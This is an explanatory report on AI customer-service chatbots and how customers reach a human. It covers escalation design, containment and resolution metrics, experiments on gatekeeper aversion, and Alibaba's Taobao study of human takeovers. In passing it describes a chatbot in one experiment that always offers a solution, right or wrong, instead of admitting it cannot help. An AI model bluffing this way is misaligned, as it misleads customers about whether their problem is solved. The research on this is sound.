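# AI customer service chatbots as a barrier to reaching a person

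## How automated customer service decides who reaches a person

Automated customer service is software that handles a customer's questions and complaints before a member of staff does, or instead of one. Today it is usually a service chatbot, a program that answers customers in ordinary language by text or voice. Some chatbots, known as AI agents, can also carry out tasks such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. There is usually a human representative behind the software, and the firm designs how customers get from the software to that person. Researchers know most about this route in customer support, where the customer already has a problem with something they bought. Evidence on sales enquiries is growing but conflicting, and there is very little on attempts to reach a firm's executives.

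### One disputed charge, from the contact page to a person

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 120 simulated service tasks for AI agents, includes a case in which a cash machine pays out $60 but the bank debits the account $100. The case is a useful example because the customer wants $40 back, and no answer, however clear, will settle that.

The channels a company offers on its contact page partly determine whether a customer can reach a person. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, interviewed managers and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs service desks for colleges and universities. Each client chose its own channels. Some offered only live staff, others offered staff and a chatbot, and at least one offered only the chatbot, with no live representative to ask for. Firms make the same choice for phone calls. The American car retailer CarMax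 now sends every incoming call to an AI voice agent first, according to PYMNTS's *CarMax Lets AI Take the Call, Not the Sale* (2026).

The customer then types the complaint to a chatbot, which works out what kind of problem it is and whether to attempt it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, describe the system used in August 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. It sorted chats into standardised issues, which an AI agent could try, and everything else, which went to staff. Fewer than 10% of chats qualified for the AI agent, but this 2024 figure is no guide to what such software can attempt now.

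The bot's permissions determine what it can do with the case. In the banking tasks that Yu and colleagues built, some tools read the customer's records, some check what kind of error occurred, some draft a dispute or record a legal notice, and some submit the dispute. A bot that can only read can confirm that $100 left the account and explain how disputes work. To file the dispute, it needs a tool that changes the bank's records, and to put the $40 back, it needs authority to spend the bank's money. In the retail half of tau-bench, an older test that *CAST* (2026) describes, 7 of the 15 tools can likewise change the shop's records.

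Firms often reserve the final step for people, even where the software could do it. At L'Oréal, AI answers shoppers' questions and tracks their orders, but a human adviser issues discount codes. Issuing a code used to take the adviser about 15 screens and 10 minutes, and now the adviser types a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its service bot, Fin. In transaction disputes and billing problems, Fin often gathers the facts, makes changes in the client's systems and then hands the case to a person for confirmation.

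An escalation moves a case from the chatbot to a human representative, or to someone with more authority. At Taobao, escalations began when monitoring software flagged a chat because the problem was beyond the AI agent or the customer had become frustrated. Staff who supervised the chats could also step in on their own judgement. Customers try to trigger escalations themselves. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports a poll of 1,001 American adults by Parloa, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. More than half had tried to get round a bot, and 43.9% of those had yelled "human" or "person". Whether this works depends on how the firm set up the system.

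The customer then waits in a queue, and the type of transfer matters as much as the length of the wait. A warm transfer passes along the customer's details and history, while a cold transfer makes the customer start again. When a human representative makes a warm transfer by phone, they may also stay on the line to introduce the case. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, customers preferred warm transfers even if they had to wait longer.

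A customer who gets past the chatbot may reach a representative who is unable to issue a $40 refund. Taobao's representatives worked from decision trees that set out the responses and actions for common problems. Dada and colleagues treat both chatbots and first-line staff as gatekeepers, a first stage that solves some cases and passes the rest to an expert.

### From telephone menus to AI agents

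Firms used automated systems to sort callers long before chatbots. Telephone menus were complex and expensive in the 1970s. In the early 1980s, cheaper hard disks let a machine store recorded speech, play the right message and respond to the keys a caller pressed. Call centres began linking their phone systems to their computers in the late 1990s, so they could use an account number keyed in at the menu to route the call to suitable staff. Voice systems became cheaper and more common in the 2000s, and many read out the phrases a caller could use and waited for one of them. Such a menu can read out a balance, but if a cash machine has paid out too little, it can do little except transfer the caller.

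Scripted chatbots applied the same logic to text. BlackBeltHelp's staff explained in November 2022 that engineers trained a bot on questions from a database, starting with the most frequent and gradually adding rarer or harder ones. Taobao's earlier chatbot used rules to classify each issue and sent those it could not resolve to staff. These systems did well on the questions their builders had foreseen.

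Language models, which compose a reply to whatever the customer writes, removed the need for much of that list-making. By 2023 Intercom was arguing that clients should pay only when its bot, Fin, resolved a conversation. In March 2026 Intercom put Fin's average resolution rate at 67% across its clients, more than 7,000 teams. An earlier account by Anthropic, whose Claude models power Fin, of its work with Intercom gave the rate as 51% before any tuning. The two figures are not directly comparable because clients tune the bot to their own business, and "resolved" has a looser meaning than it might seem.

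AI agents add the tools to act on a request, such as by processing a refund. Alibaba developed its system in May 2024 and had people supervise it because it could not reliably finish even the standardised chats. Since then, firms have become able to buy ready-made agents that handle refunds. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported at the start of December 2026 that Amazon had added such agents to its customer-service software. The firm that installs a bot now largely decides whether it may issue refunds.

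### Three faults that feel like one

A bad encounter with a service chatbot can be any of three experiences with different causes and solutions, though people tend to describe them as one.

*The bot cannot solve the problem.* It misreads the complaint, lacks the information or has no authority to act. In the cash-machine case, it politely explains the dispute policy but does not file a dispute. A better model or wider permissions for the current one may help.

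*There is no visible way to reach a person.* The chat window has no button for one, the contact page lists no number, and typing "human" brings back the same menu. This is a design fault that a more capable bot does not fix. The firm has to add a way to reach a person and assign staff to respond.

After finding the option to reach a person, the customer waits in a queue and then repeats the whole story to someone who has seen none of it. More staff would shorten the wait, and a warm transfer, in which the agent is briefed before taking over, would spare the customer the repetition.

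The faults often occur together but can occur separately. A weak bot delays the customer by a minute or so if the exit is prominent and the queue is short. A very good bot with no exit leaves fewer people stuck, but they are likely to be those with unusual problems. A slow exit can also put off customers who have not yet tried the bot. Some show what researchers call gatekeeper aversion, avoiding a first stage that might fail and end in a transfer even when it is quicker on average.

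When Parloa asked for the most frustrating thing about customer service, the top answer was a bot that does not understand, with 25.9%. Long hold times drew 22.8% and repeated transfers 13.4%. Tangermann reasonably leads with the bot, but waiting and transfers together come to 36.2%. Not all of that is due to automation, since people also wait on hold at firms with no chatbot. None of these answers specifically measures frustration at having no way to reach a person, although the number of people who try to get round bots suggests that many look for one.

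### The containment rate, and why giving up counts as success

Firms often assess their chatbots by the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without the customer reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved.

In an invented example, 100 customers contact a bank's chatbot about disputed charges. The bot settles 50 of the cases. Another 30 customers ask for a person, reach one and get their money back, and the remaining 20 give up. The containment rate, which is the share of customers who never reach a person, is 70%, though the bot solved only 50 problems. If the bank then moves the link to a representative three screens deeper, and 10 of the 30 customers who would have found it give up too, containment rises to 80% while the number of customers whose problem is solved falls from 80 to 70. Anyone tracking only the containment rate would see an improvement, and would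 welcome it because contacts that never reach staff also cost less.

Vendors tend to advertise a resolution rate instead, which sounds stricter and in some ways is. According to a comparison of published definitions by Outlearn, itself a vendor, Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, but also when the customer leaves without asking for more. Its rival Zendesk counts one only after 72 hours of silence and an AI evaluation confirming that the answer was relevant, though a relevant answer may still not get a customer's $40 back. Silence was the most common outcome in Outlearn's own collection of conversations. Fin's 67% resolution rate therefore includes both satisfied customers and people who simply left, and the share of each can't be determined from the figure.

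Intercom takes back a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation. But a customer who finds the answer useless and emails three days later still counts as resolved, according to an August 2026 post on its user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*. Another user, bosbeest, complained in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* about how Intercom infers success. Intercom replied that it bills for a resolution when the customer gets an answer and does not ask for further help, and that a later message from a human colleague does not by itself cancel the charge.

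Repeat contact is a less misleading measure. Wang and colleagues found that Taobao customers came back about the same issue within seven days after 43% of the 680,676 chats in their data. Human staff handled the great majority of those chats, so a chatbot's repeat rate means little without the rate for staff who handle similar cases.

### How common these systems are, and what they can do

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on which firms are surveyed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a U.S. Census Bureau working paper, draws on a nationally representative survey of American businesses. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The three most common uses were sales and marketing, strategy, and IT, with 41% of adopters using AI for IT. Customer service was not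 among the top three, so at most 41% of adopters, or roughly 7% of all firms, could have used AI for it. The share of all firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Surveys by companies that sell the technology have produced very different results. Talkdesk, a maker of customer-service software, found that 98% of organisations used AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience* (2026). Only 15% had both AI agents and the links between departments that the agents need to settle a request from start to finish. In a survey by Sinch, a communications company, 62% of companies had AI agents serving customers and 74% had withdrawn at least one, TechRadar reported in May 2026.

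Firm size probably explains much of the gap. The Census Bureau counts every small business, including those with no service desk, while vendors care about firms that might buy from them. In finance, information and professional services, 50% to 60% of very large American firms used AI for some purpose. A customer is more likely to meet a chatbot at one of these firms than at a corner shop. In Switzerland, more than a third of companies use AI agents in customer service, mainly to support staff, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten gewinnen im Schweizer Kundenservice an Boden* (2026).

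The research firm Gartner surveyed 199 heads of customer service in April and May 2026 for *AI Spending by Customer Service Leaders Has Surged by 38%* (2026), and found that their AI spending had risen by 38% while their total budgets had grown by just 2%. They still rated telephone and live chat as their most valuable channels, but expected AI chatbots to take first place within two years. In Gartner's *85% of Service and Support Leaders are Expanding Human Agent Responsibilities* (2026), 31% of leaders had made or planned layoffs because of AI, while 85% were widening the jobs of the representatives they had.

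Gartner's *Customers Are 3x More Likely to Use Third-Party GenAI Than Company-Provided Chatbots* (2026), based on 3,566 customers, found no statistically significant change since 2022 in the use of companies' own chatbots. Gartner analyst Eric Keller attributes this more to a mismatch with customers' expectations than to limits of the technology. Many company chatbots still mainly answer questions, while 58% of customers who use generative AI have had it complete a task for them.

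The software can act. In Yu and colleagues' banking tasks, AI agents reached the right result in 94% of runs, but they did so while following every required step in only 6%. In the cash-machine case, for example, if the bank wants a spoken complaint confirmed in writing, American rules require it to tell the customer so and give an address. An agent could file the dispute correctly but break the procedure by leaving this out.

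The 6% comes from a harsh test in which one missed requirement failed a run. The customers were simulated, and an AI model did part of the grading, with 88% accuracy against a human expert on the conversations the team had used to develop it. The seven models tested were also older than the ones used as graders, so the newest systems may well do better. Still, a bank that sees agents file the right dispute but skip the notice has a reason to keep a person at the final step, whether or not it wants to save money on the earlier ones.

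## Why customers avoid a chatbot that would save them time

A bank customer with a disputed charge may be able to choose between trying a chatbot first and queueing for a human representative straight away. Many customers prefer the queue, even when the chatbot would be quicker on average. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), who also interviewed BlackBeltHelp's staff, studied this choice with a survey and three experiments in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, later published in a journal as *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?* They conclude that customers mainly dislike a process that may fail partway and pass them on to someone else, and that dislike of machines plays a smaller part.

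### When skipping the bot is the quicker choice

Their model compares two routes to a solved problem. In simplified notation, a customer who goes straight to a representative spends W minutes, including both the queue and the conversation. A customer who tries the bot spends b minutes with it. With probability p the bot fails, and the customer then spends another V minutes queueing for a representative and dealing with them. The bot route takes b + pV minutes on average, so a customer who cares only about average time should pick the bot when

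b + pV < W.

Suppose W is 10 minutes, b is 2 and V is 10. The bot is then quicker on average unless it fails more than 80% of the time. The threshold is this high because a customer loses only two minutes when the bot fails, then joins the same queue they would have joined anyway.

The bot has to succeed much more often if its failures also make the remaining steps take longer. If V is 15 minutes, because the customer has to hunt for a phone number and then explain the problem again, the bot is quicker only if it fails less than about 53% of the time.

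Kagan and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how often chatbots failed. They asked 400 Americans, about half in June 2022 and the rest in July 2023, to recall a recent dealing with a chatbot or a human representative. Chatbots resolved 34% of requests in the first wave and 42% in the second, while representatives resolved about 79% and 87%. Average satisfaction was 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for representatives. But chatbots were much faster to reach. More than three quarters of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with roughly a quarter to a third of those who dealt with a representative.

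These results imply that the bots failed 66% of the time in 2022 and 58% in 2023. If V is 10 minutes, the bot route takes an average of 8.6 minutes at the 2022 failure rate or 7.8 at the 2023 rate, which beats the 10-minute direct route. If V is 15, it takes 11.9 or 10.7 minutes, so avoiding the bot is rational. The direct route becomes faster when V passes about 12 minutes at the 2022 rate, or about 14 at the 2023 rate.

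V was probably often long. Kagan and colleagues found that 23% of chatbot users in the 2022 wave were transferred to a representative, 30% had to call a different number and 13% never got the problem solved. In 2023 the shares were 27%, 14% and 17%. The model assumes that every failed case goes to a representative who solves it, which makes the chatbot look better than it was for many of these customers.

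These findings rely on people's memories, and a frustrating chatbot is easier to remember than one that correctly gave the opening hours. People may also take harder or easier problems to staff than to chatbots, so the two resolution rates aren't directly comparable. The survey is old, and its first wave took place before ChatGPT was released.

Newer figures differ too much to settle the matter. In a 2026 survey of 2,000 consumers by Ada, which sells AI customer service, 24% said AI alone had fully resolved their most recent interaction. Gladly, another vendor, found that 88% of American adults who use AI support said it had resolved their issue, according to EMARKETER's *AI customer service resolves issues but fails to build brand loyalty*. Ada's question was stricter because cases that a person finished didn't count as resolved. If we read the two figures as failure rates of 76% and 12%,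 the bot route in the example with the 15-minute V takes 13.4 minutes or 3.8 minutes. A customer can't easily know which figure is closer to the truth for a particular firm.

### Forty seconds in a line

The survey can't show whether people avoid bots that would save them time, because nobody knows how long the other route would have taken. The experiments solved this by telling participants the times and the odds that the chatbot would fail. Kagan and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each of them 33 choices between two lines. In the line that stood for a human representative, participants waited and then had one short interaction. In the line that stood for a chatbot, the interaction began at once, but if it failed, participants had to wait and then have a second interaction with a representative.

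The choices came in three sets of 11. The bot line's success rate rose gradually from 25% to 75% in one set, its speed gradually improved in another, and the wait after a failure gradually got shorter in the third. In each set, the direct line was quicker on average in five choices, the bot line in five, and they tied in one. Someone who cared only about average time would therefore pick the bot line about 5.5 times out of 11.

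Participants then had to wait through three of their choices, drawn at random, before they collected a fixed payment that averaged $6.65 in the short version of the experiment and $8.14 in the long one. Because choosing the slower line could lengthen their own wait, these choices are more informative than answers to a hypothetical question. But the waits were short. In the short version, the direct line took 40 seconds and the bot line averaged between 30 and 50, so the bot could save at most 10 seconds on average. The long version doubled these times.

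### Separating a dislike of transfers from a dislike of risk

People might avoid the bot line because they dislike being served in separate stages (transfer aversion) or not knowing how long the service will take (risk aversion), which together make up gatekeeper aversion. They may also dislike dealing with a machine even when it performs as well as a person (algorithm aversion). Kagan and colleagues separated these reasons in their first experiment by adding them one at a time. They recruited 771 people and analysed data from the 597 who passed checks for comprehension and consistency.

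| What participants chose between | What could put them off the two-stage line | Participants analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed lines with fixed times, one of which always had two stages | Transfers | 207 |
| Two unnamed lines, one of which might end after its first stage or go on to another | Transfers and risk | 183 |
| The same two lines, now labelled as a live agent and a chatbot | Transfers, risk and the machine | 207 |

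When the lines had fixed times and no labels, participants picked the two-stage line on average 4.47 times out of 11 in the short version and 4.32 in the long one. They would have picked it 5.5 times if they had only wanted to save time. Neither dislike of chatbots nor uncertainty about the wait can explain the difference. Participants gave up a few seconds to have one continuous service.

Uncertainty had a much larger effect. In Kagan and colleagues' statistical model, the odds that a participant would pick the two-stage line were about eight times higher when its length was certain than when the first stage might fail. This fits the ordinary experience of preferring a known 10-minute wait to one that could be two minutes or 17.

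Calling the lines a live agent and a chatbot added little. It made practically no difference in the short version. In the long version, it cut the odds of choosing the bot by about two thirds, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only because Kagan and colleagues tested for an effect in one direction. Across all versions, when the two-stage line was quicker, its use was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if people had chosen to save time, and most of that shortfall appeared without any mention of a chatbot.

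Kagan and colleagues also used the choices to estimate how heavily each part of the wait weighed on people. A second of waiting or service after the bot had failed counted as much as 1.23 seconds of waiting or service in the direct line. Applying this weight to the earlier example means extending an estimate based on seconds to minutes. With W and V both at 10 minutes, a customer who cares only about time tolerates a failure rate of up to 80%, but the extra weight lowers that limit to about 65%. At the 2022 failure rate of 66%, a customer who applies the extra weight would skip the bot, even though it would save them 1.4 minutes on average.

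### When it matters that the bot is a machine

Before the main experiment, Kagan and colleagues ran two small tests in which the bot and the person performed equally well. In one, 113 participants tried a 20-second interaction with each, then chose one for a longer interaction; 56 picked the person. In the other, 100 participants chose between two identical processes, each with a 50% chance of failing at the first stage, and 49 picked the one that started with a person. A preference of several percentage points could easily go undetected in groups this small. But the nearly even splits make a strong dislike of machines themselves unlikely, at least in this setting, where the "person" was only a label and a picture.

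The third experiment made the human line more realistic. It used the short version, in which labels alone had made no difference, and analysed 177 of 222 recruits. In one group, research assistants who did not know the hypotheses played the representatives and chatted with participants from a script. Use of the bot line fell by 7 percentage points compared with labels alone. In the other group, participants had to hold down a button on the human line but still pressed keys when prompted on the bot line, and bot use fell by about 10 points.

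The live chat is the better evidence of the two. Holding a button was supposed to feel more like dealing with a person than pressing keys did, but in a separate check without labels, people were about as likely to call holding a button human-like (31%) as pressing keys (27%). Some participants may just have found holding a button less fiddly.

Kagan and colleagues interpret these results to mean that algorithm aversion amplifies gatekeeper aversion. Algorithm aversion was too weak to detect on its own. It appeared only when the bot was also a gatekeeper that might fail, and when either the waits were longer or the human alternative was more vivid. They suggest that customers have come to associate chatbots with being passed along. If so, a bot that rarely failed would lose most of its stigma. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for amplification is weaker than the evidence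 for gatekeeper aversion itself, and no condition tested a bot that almost never fails.

In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) found in lab and field studies that people rate identical service lower when a bot provides it. They think this is because customers believe firms automate for their own benefit, for example to cut costs. People who thought they were dealing with a bot gave lower ratings whether or not they were right, according to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023). Wang and colleagues also found lower ratings at Taobao for chats that the AI agent finished alone, which they attributed to the agent's communication style.

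These findings can be reconciled because Castelo and colleagues measured what people thought of a service, while Kagan and colleagues measured which line people would join when their own time was at stake. A customer can reasonably use a bot because it is as quick as a person and still think less of the firm for using one. The participants on Prolific also had no company to suspect of cutting costs at their expense.

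Opinion polls disagree about how much a chatbot's performance matters. The research firm Metrigy found that 84.9% of consumers prefer a human representative to an AI agent, and that 80.1% still do when assured that either would resolve the issue, according to Smart Customer Service's *85% of Consumers Prefer Interacting with Humans vs. AI Agents*. This suggests that performance hardly matters. But in the 2023 wave of Kagan and colleagues' survey, 54% said they prefer representatives because they can handle more complicated requests, and only 16% because they like dealing with a human. The experiments are a better guide to what customers will do, if not to how they will feel, because participants had to give up a few seconds to get a person, while poll respondents only had to state a preference.

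### Getting more people to try the bot

The second experiment tested two simple remedies and compared them with the labelled lines from the first experiment. Kagan and colleagues recruited another 539 people and analysed data from 427 of them. One group saw the average total time for each line next to every choice. The other group used a bot that always offered a solution, right or wrong, whereas the bot in the first experiment had told people when it couldn't help.

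Stating the average times raised use of the bot by up to 20 percentage points in the long version but had no clear effect in the short one. In the short version, people were roughly 5 to 10 points more likely to choose a bot that admitted its limits, at least when it was the quicker line, but in the long version this made no clear difference. Kagan and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to how a service is presented when little time is at stake, and to efficiency when there is more to lose. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing a pattern they had not predicted, so it needs its own test. The practical advice is modest enough to follow anyway, and Gartner (2026) likewise tells firms to say clearly what their chatbot can do.

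Stating the average times changed some participants' choices, even though it only did the arithmetic for them. Some of them had presumably been misjudging the average wait. If so, what looks like gatekeeper aversion is partly difficulty with arithmetic, although many people still avoided the quicker line when they were shown the times. In Kagan and colleagues' estimates, stating the times cut the extra weight on the minutes after a failure from 23% to 15%. At the lower weight, the customer in the earlier example would tolerate a bot that fails up to about 69% of the time, and would try the 2022 bot after all.

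Another remedy is a priority queue, which gives customers a shorter wait for a representative if the bot has failed them. In all the experiments, people chose the bot line more often when the wait after a failure was shorter. Kagan and colleagues then simulated a firm where customers coming from the bot waited 10% less than those who went straight to the queue. They found that the firm could cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7% at best, depending on how good the bot was. This was more than either of the other remedies saved alone. All three together saved up to 19.7%.

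The firm saves because more customers try the bot, and those it satisfies don't need a representative. The saving was greatest when the bot solved half its cases and the queue was of medium length, because hardly anyone has a reason to try the bot when the queue is very short, and most people try it without encouragement when the queue is very long.

The 19.7% is a poor basis for a budget because it comes from a simulation in which every interaction lasts 20 seconds and the firm starts with a bot that bluffs, no stated waits and a single queue for everyone. A firm that already does better on some of these has less to gain. The simulation also kept the average wait the same, so customers who skip the bot wait longer so that those who tried it can wait less. That seems unfair to someone who correctly judges that the bot can't give them a refund. The abstract of the journal version omits both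 the remedies and the 19.7%. It describes an illustrative case in which customers' reactions change how much a firm should spend on its bot and its staff, and a firm that fails to foresee those reactions has higher costs.

### From an online experiment to a missing $40

These experiments show well why people choose one line over another, but they are a much weaker guide to how many customers will avoid a given firm's bot. Participants had no problem to solve. The bot's failure delayed them by less than two minutes at worst, a representative always resolved the matter afterwards, and they knew the odds in advance. A customer who is short $40 has to guess the odds, probably from the last few bots they used, and may fear that the bot will leave them with no way to resolve the problem.

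Most of these differences suggest that people would be warier of a chatbot in a real dispute. Bot use was 4.4 percentage points lower in the long version of the first experiment, and it fell again when participants could chat with a real person. But an increase from 40 seconds to 80 is small, and it would be rash to extrapolate from it to a half-hour call with a bank.

Transfers are also worse in practice than in the experiments, where participants had no story to repeat. The experiments therefore could not measure the added unpleasantness of repeating one after a cold transfer. In separate work on service desk design, Dada and colleagues assumed that a minute is twice as unpleasant as usual after a cold transfer and 1.25 times as unpleasant after a warm one. They chose those numbers for a worked example, guided by their survey on transfers, and did not measure them.

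There are also reasons to expect less avoidance. Participants who had used chatbots in everyday life chose the bot line more often than those who never had. Familiarity may therefore reduce avoidance, although people who like bots are also more likely to have used one. And someone on hold with a bank at home can put the phone on speaker and cook dinner, so a long queue is less of a burden than it was for participants watching a progress bar.

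The largest difference between the experiments and real life may be that real customers often can't choose their channel. In the survey by Kagan and colleagues, 73% of chatbot users in 2022 and 61% in 2023 said the firm had not offered them a choice. These customers can't avoid the bot by joining another line, so they try to get past it. Twilio, which sells communications software, found that 83% of Australians try to avoid AI agents and spend an average of 101 seconds trying to reach a person, while the AI saves them 63 seconds (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians shun AI customer service for human help*).

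Gatekeeper aversion may explain only some of the 101 seconds that people spend avoiding the bot, because the 63 seconds it would save them is an average. A customer whose problem the bot can't solve saves nothing by staying with it, and can reasonably spend 101 seconds to reach someone who can help. Twilio's averages mix these customers with people who would have been better off letting the bot try.

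## What happens when the chatbot fails and a person takes over

A Taobao customer paid 653 yuan for a product and was refunded only 598. The AI agent that answered the complaint apologised, looked at a screenshot of the refund and replied that there was no issue. A human representative then took over the chat, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid back the rest.

Wang and colleagues use this chat as an example in their study of Taobao, which is the best evidence available on what happens after a bot fails and hands the customer to a person. Gatekeeper aversion is partly a fear of these handoffs. At Taobao, they went well when the AI agent couldn't handle a request, and badly when the customer was already frustrated.

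### How the Taobao experiment worked

Alibaba randomly selected 647 of the roughly 38,000 gig workers who answer Taobao's customers and split them into two groups by employee number. For 302 of them, the AI agent took the first turn in some chats from 15 to 31 August 2024. The other 345 answered all their chats themselves. Neither group had the AI agent in the first two weeks of August, so Wang and colleagues could compare how much each group's results changed. The data include 680,676 chats across both periods.

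The standardised chats that the AI agent could try made up 5.8% of the total. More than half of those it answered were about payments. Taobao's software sorted the control group's chats in the same way, which allowed a fair comparison between the AI agent's chats and similar ones that a person answered from the start.

The AI agent used the customer's order and earlier chats to identify the problem, asked follow-up questions and then took the step the procedure prescribed. A worker supervised each chat on a separate screen while dealing with other customers. Workers typically had about three chats open, so they could not read everything as it arrived. They relied on monitoring software with separate alarms for requests the AI agent could not handle and for customers who seemed frustrated or doubted whoever was answering. Workers could also take over without an alarm, and whoever took over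 finished the chat.

In the chats that the AI agent could try, average duration fell by 16.8% and ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The rate at which customers came back about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. This increase was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for an increase of about five points, and Wang and colleagues found a significant increase of 2.5 points when they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day.

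The same workers did slightly better in the chats they handled alone. Ratings of these chats rose by 0.091 points, and the chats were 1.8% shorter. Wang and colleagues think the AI agent freed up some of the workers' attention. Activity logs fit this explanation, though the change was small. Workers spent about six seconds less per chat looking at something else, against an average of 213 seconds.

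People handled 94% of all chats alone, so this small gain more than made up for the large loss in the rest. The average rating across all chats rose by 0.055 points, which was not statistically significant. A manager who watched only that average would not have noticed that the AI agent's customers were less happy.

### Four ways a chat could end

A person took over 65% of the chats that the AI agent started, even though Taobao had picked these chats for being standardised. To see how the takeovers went, Wang and colleagues paired each of 11,069 chats with one from the control group. The paired chats concerned the same kind of problem, opened with similar frustration and urgency, and involved customers and workers with similar histories. The table shows how the AI agent's chats differed from their pairs.

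| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the monitor detected a request beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: the monitor detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The worker stepped in before any alarm | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
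| The AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

The durations in the table differ from Wang and colleagues' figures because they estimated changes on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages. This introduces little error when changes are small but a lot when they are large. The 64.6% fall they report for chats that the AI agent finished alone is really about 48%, and the overall fall of 16.8% is about 15.5%.

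After a technical escalation, customers rated the chat as highly as one that a person had handled throughout, and were no more likely to contact support again. They lost some time, but the chatbot's failed attempt seems to have done no other harm. This is encouraging for firms, because technical escalations were by far the most common kind of takeover.

Emotional escalations did worse on every measure. These chats were one and a half times as long as the chats they were paired with, ratings were almost a full point lower, and more customers had to return with the same problem. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings fell by less, and repeat contacts appear to have fallen.

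The chats that the AI agent handled alone differ from the rest because customers disliked them but did not come back more often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's communication style. Weighting each rating in the table by its share of chats gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the main experiment, and two thirds of that fall comes from chats that nobody took over. Emotional escalations lowered ratings the most per chat, but they were too rare to explain the overall fall. Better handling of takeovers alone would therefore not have restored the AI agent's ratings.

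### Why frustrated customers were hard to win back

Wang and colleagues suggest that the help came too late. The frustration alarm tended to go off towards the end of a chat, after negative feeling had built up, while technical alarms and workers' own interventions came much earlier. Judging by their averages, a customer had about seven exchanges with the AI agent before an emotional escalation, compared with three or four before the other kinds.

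The researchers also think the workers who took over these chats tried less hard. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10 after a technical one. They took the initiative, for example by explaining or following up without being asked, in 44% of chats after an emotional escalation and 57% after a technical one. They also scored lower for seeking information and offering solutions, but showed about as much empathy as in other takeovers. An AI model rated these behaviours from the transcripts, and its ratings matched those of human annotators more than 85% of the time.

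In *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, the study's co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu says workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn an angry customer around. Lu describes this as learned helplessness.

This is plausible, but the evidence for reduced effort is mixed. Workers accounted for only 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations, compared with 65% in technical ones, which Wang and colleagues count as a sign of low engagement. But most of that gap arises because the AI agent had talked for longer before emotional escalations. Workers replied only about a second more slowly after emotional escalations than after technical ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have asked fewer questions because the customer had already answered them. The drop in initiative is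 harder to explain without reduced effort, though nobody asked the workers what they were thinking.

Pay may also have played a part. Workers earned a bonus for quality on the chats they handled alone, but their pay for chats that the AI agent could try depended on volume, so they had little to gain from spending 10 minutes winning back a furious customer. The same pay rule covered all takeovers, so it can't by itself explain why emotional ones got less effort, but it would have meant workers had less to lose by giving up.

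### What the comparison can't settle

Alibaba could randomise which workers had the AI agent but not which customers got angry, so the four-way comparison relies on matching. Wang and colleagues matched emotional escalations to human-handled chats that had started in much the same way. Customers in the matched chats might also have become frustrated, or they might have been content by the end. The fall of 0.928 points therefore combines the effect of a person taking over late with the tendency of frustrated customers to give low ratings. A fairer test would compare the escalated customers with customers who had become equally frustrated with a person.

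The opposite problem affects the chats that the AI agent finished alone. No alarm went off in these chats, so they probably went more smoothly than average, but customers still rated them 0.858 points lower than the chats they were paired with. If anything, this figure understates how much customers disliked the AI agent.

The advantage of workers' own interventions over emotional escalations is also less certain than it appears in the table. Their ratings differ by about 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The nine-point gap in repeat contacts is too large to be due to chance, but workers chose when to step in, and they may have chosen customers who were easier to help.

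Customers rated only 17% of chats, and those who leave ratings may not be typical. In the emotional comparison, customers rated 23% of chats, compared with 15% to 17% in the other three, so frustration may have prompted some ratings. Taobao recorded repeat contacts for everyone, so that measure doesn't have this weakness.

Finally, the AI agent dates from 2024. A current one could probably handle more requests, which would reduce technical escalations. The effect on emotional escalations is harder to predict. A more capable agent should frustrate fewer people, but those people will tend to have more difficult problems.

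### Customers who arrive angry

At Taobao, the average customer whose chat ended in an emotional escalation was fairly calm at the start. But many people are already angry when they contact customer service, and the bot's design can make things worse for them. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues tested whether giving the bot a name and a face helps.

One study began with 461,689 chatbot sessions from a European branch of a mobile phone company, recorded in 2016 and 2017. The bot had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing her likes and dislikes. Among customers who used angry words, those who addressed the bot by name gave lower ratings than those who didn't. Among customers who used no angry words, addressing the bot by name was not associated with lower ratings. This is only a correlation, and some angry customers may have used the name sarcastically.

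Four online experiments gave firmer evidence. In the first, 197 people imagined that they had bought a broken camera shortly before a trip. Some read a version meant to make them angry, in which the delivery was late and the company had already put them on hold and transferred them between representatives. Everyone then dealt with one of two chatbots, either "Jamie", which had a portrait and wrote in the first person, or a plain "Automated Customer Service Center". Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain bot 2.58. Calm participants rated the two about equally.

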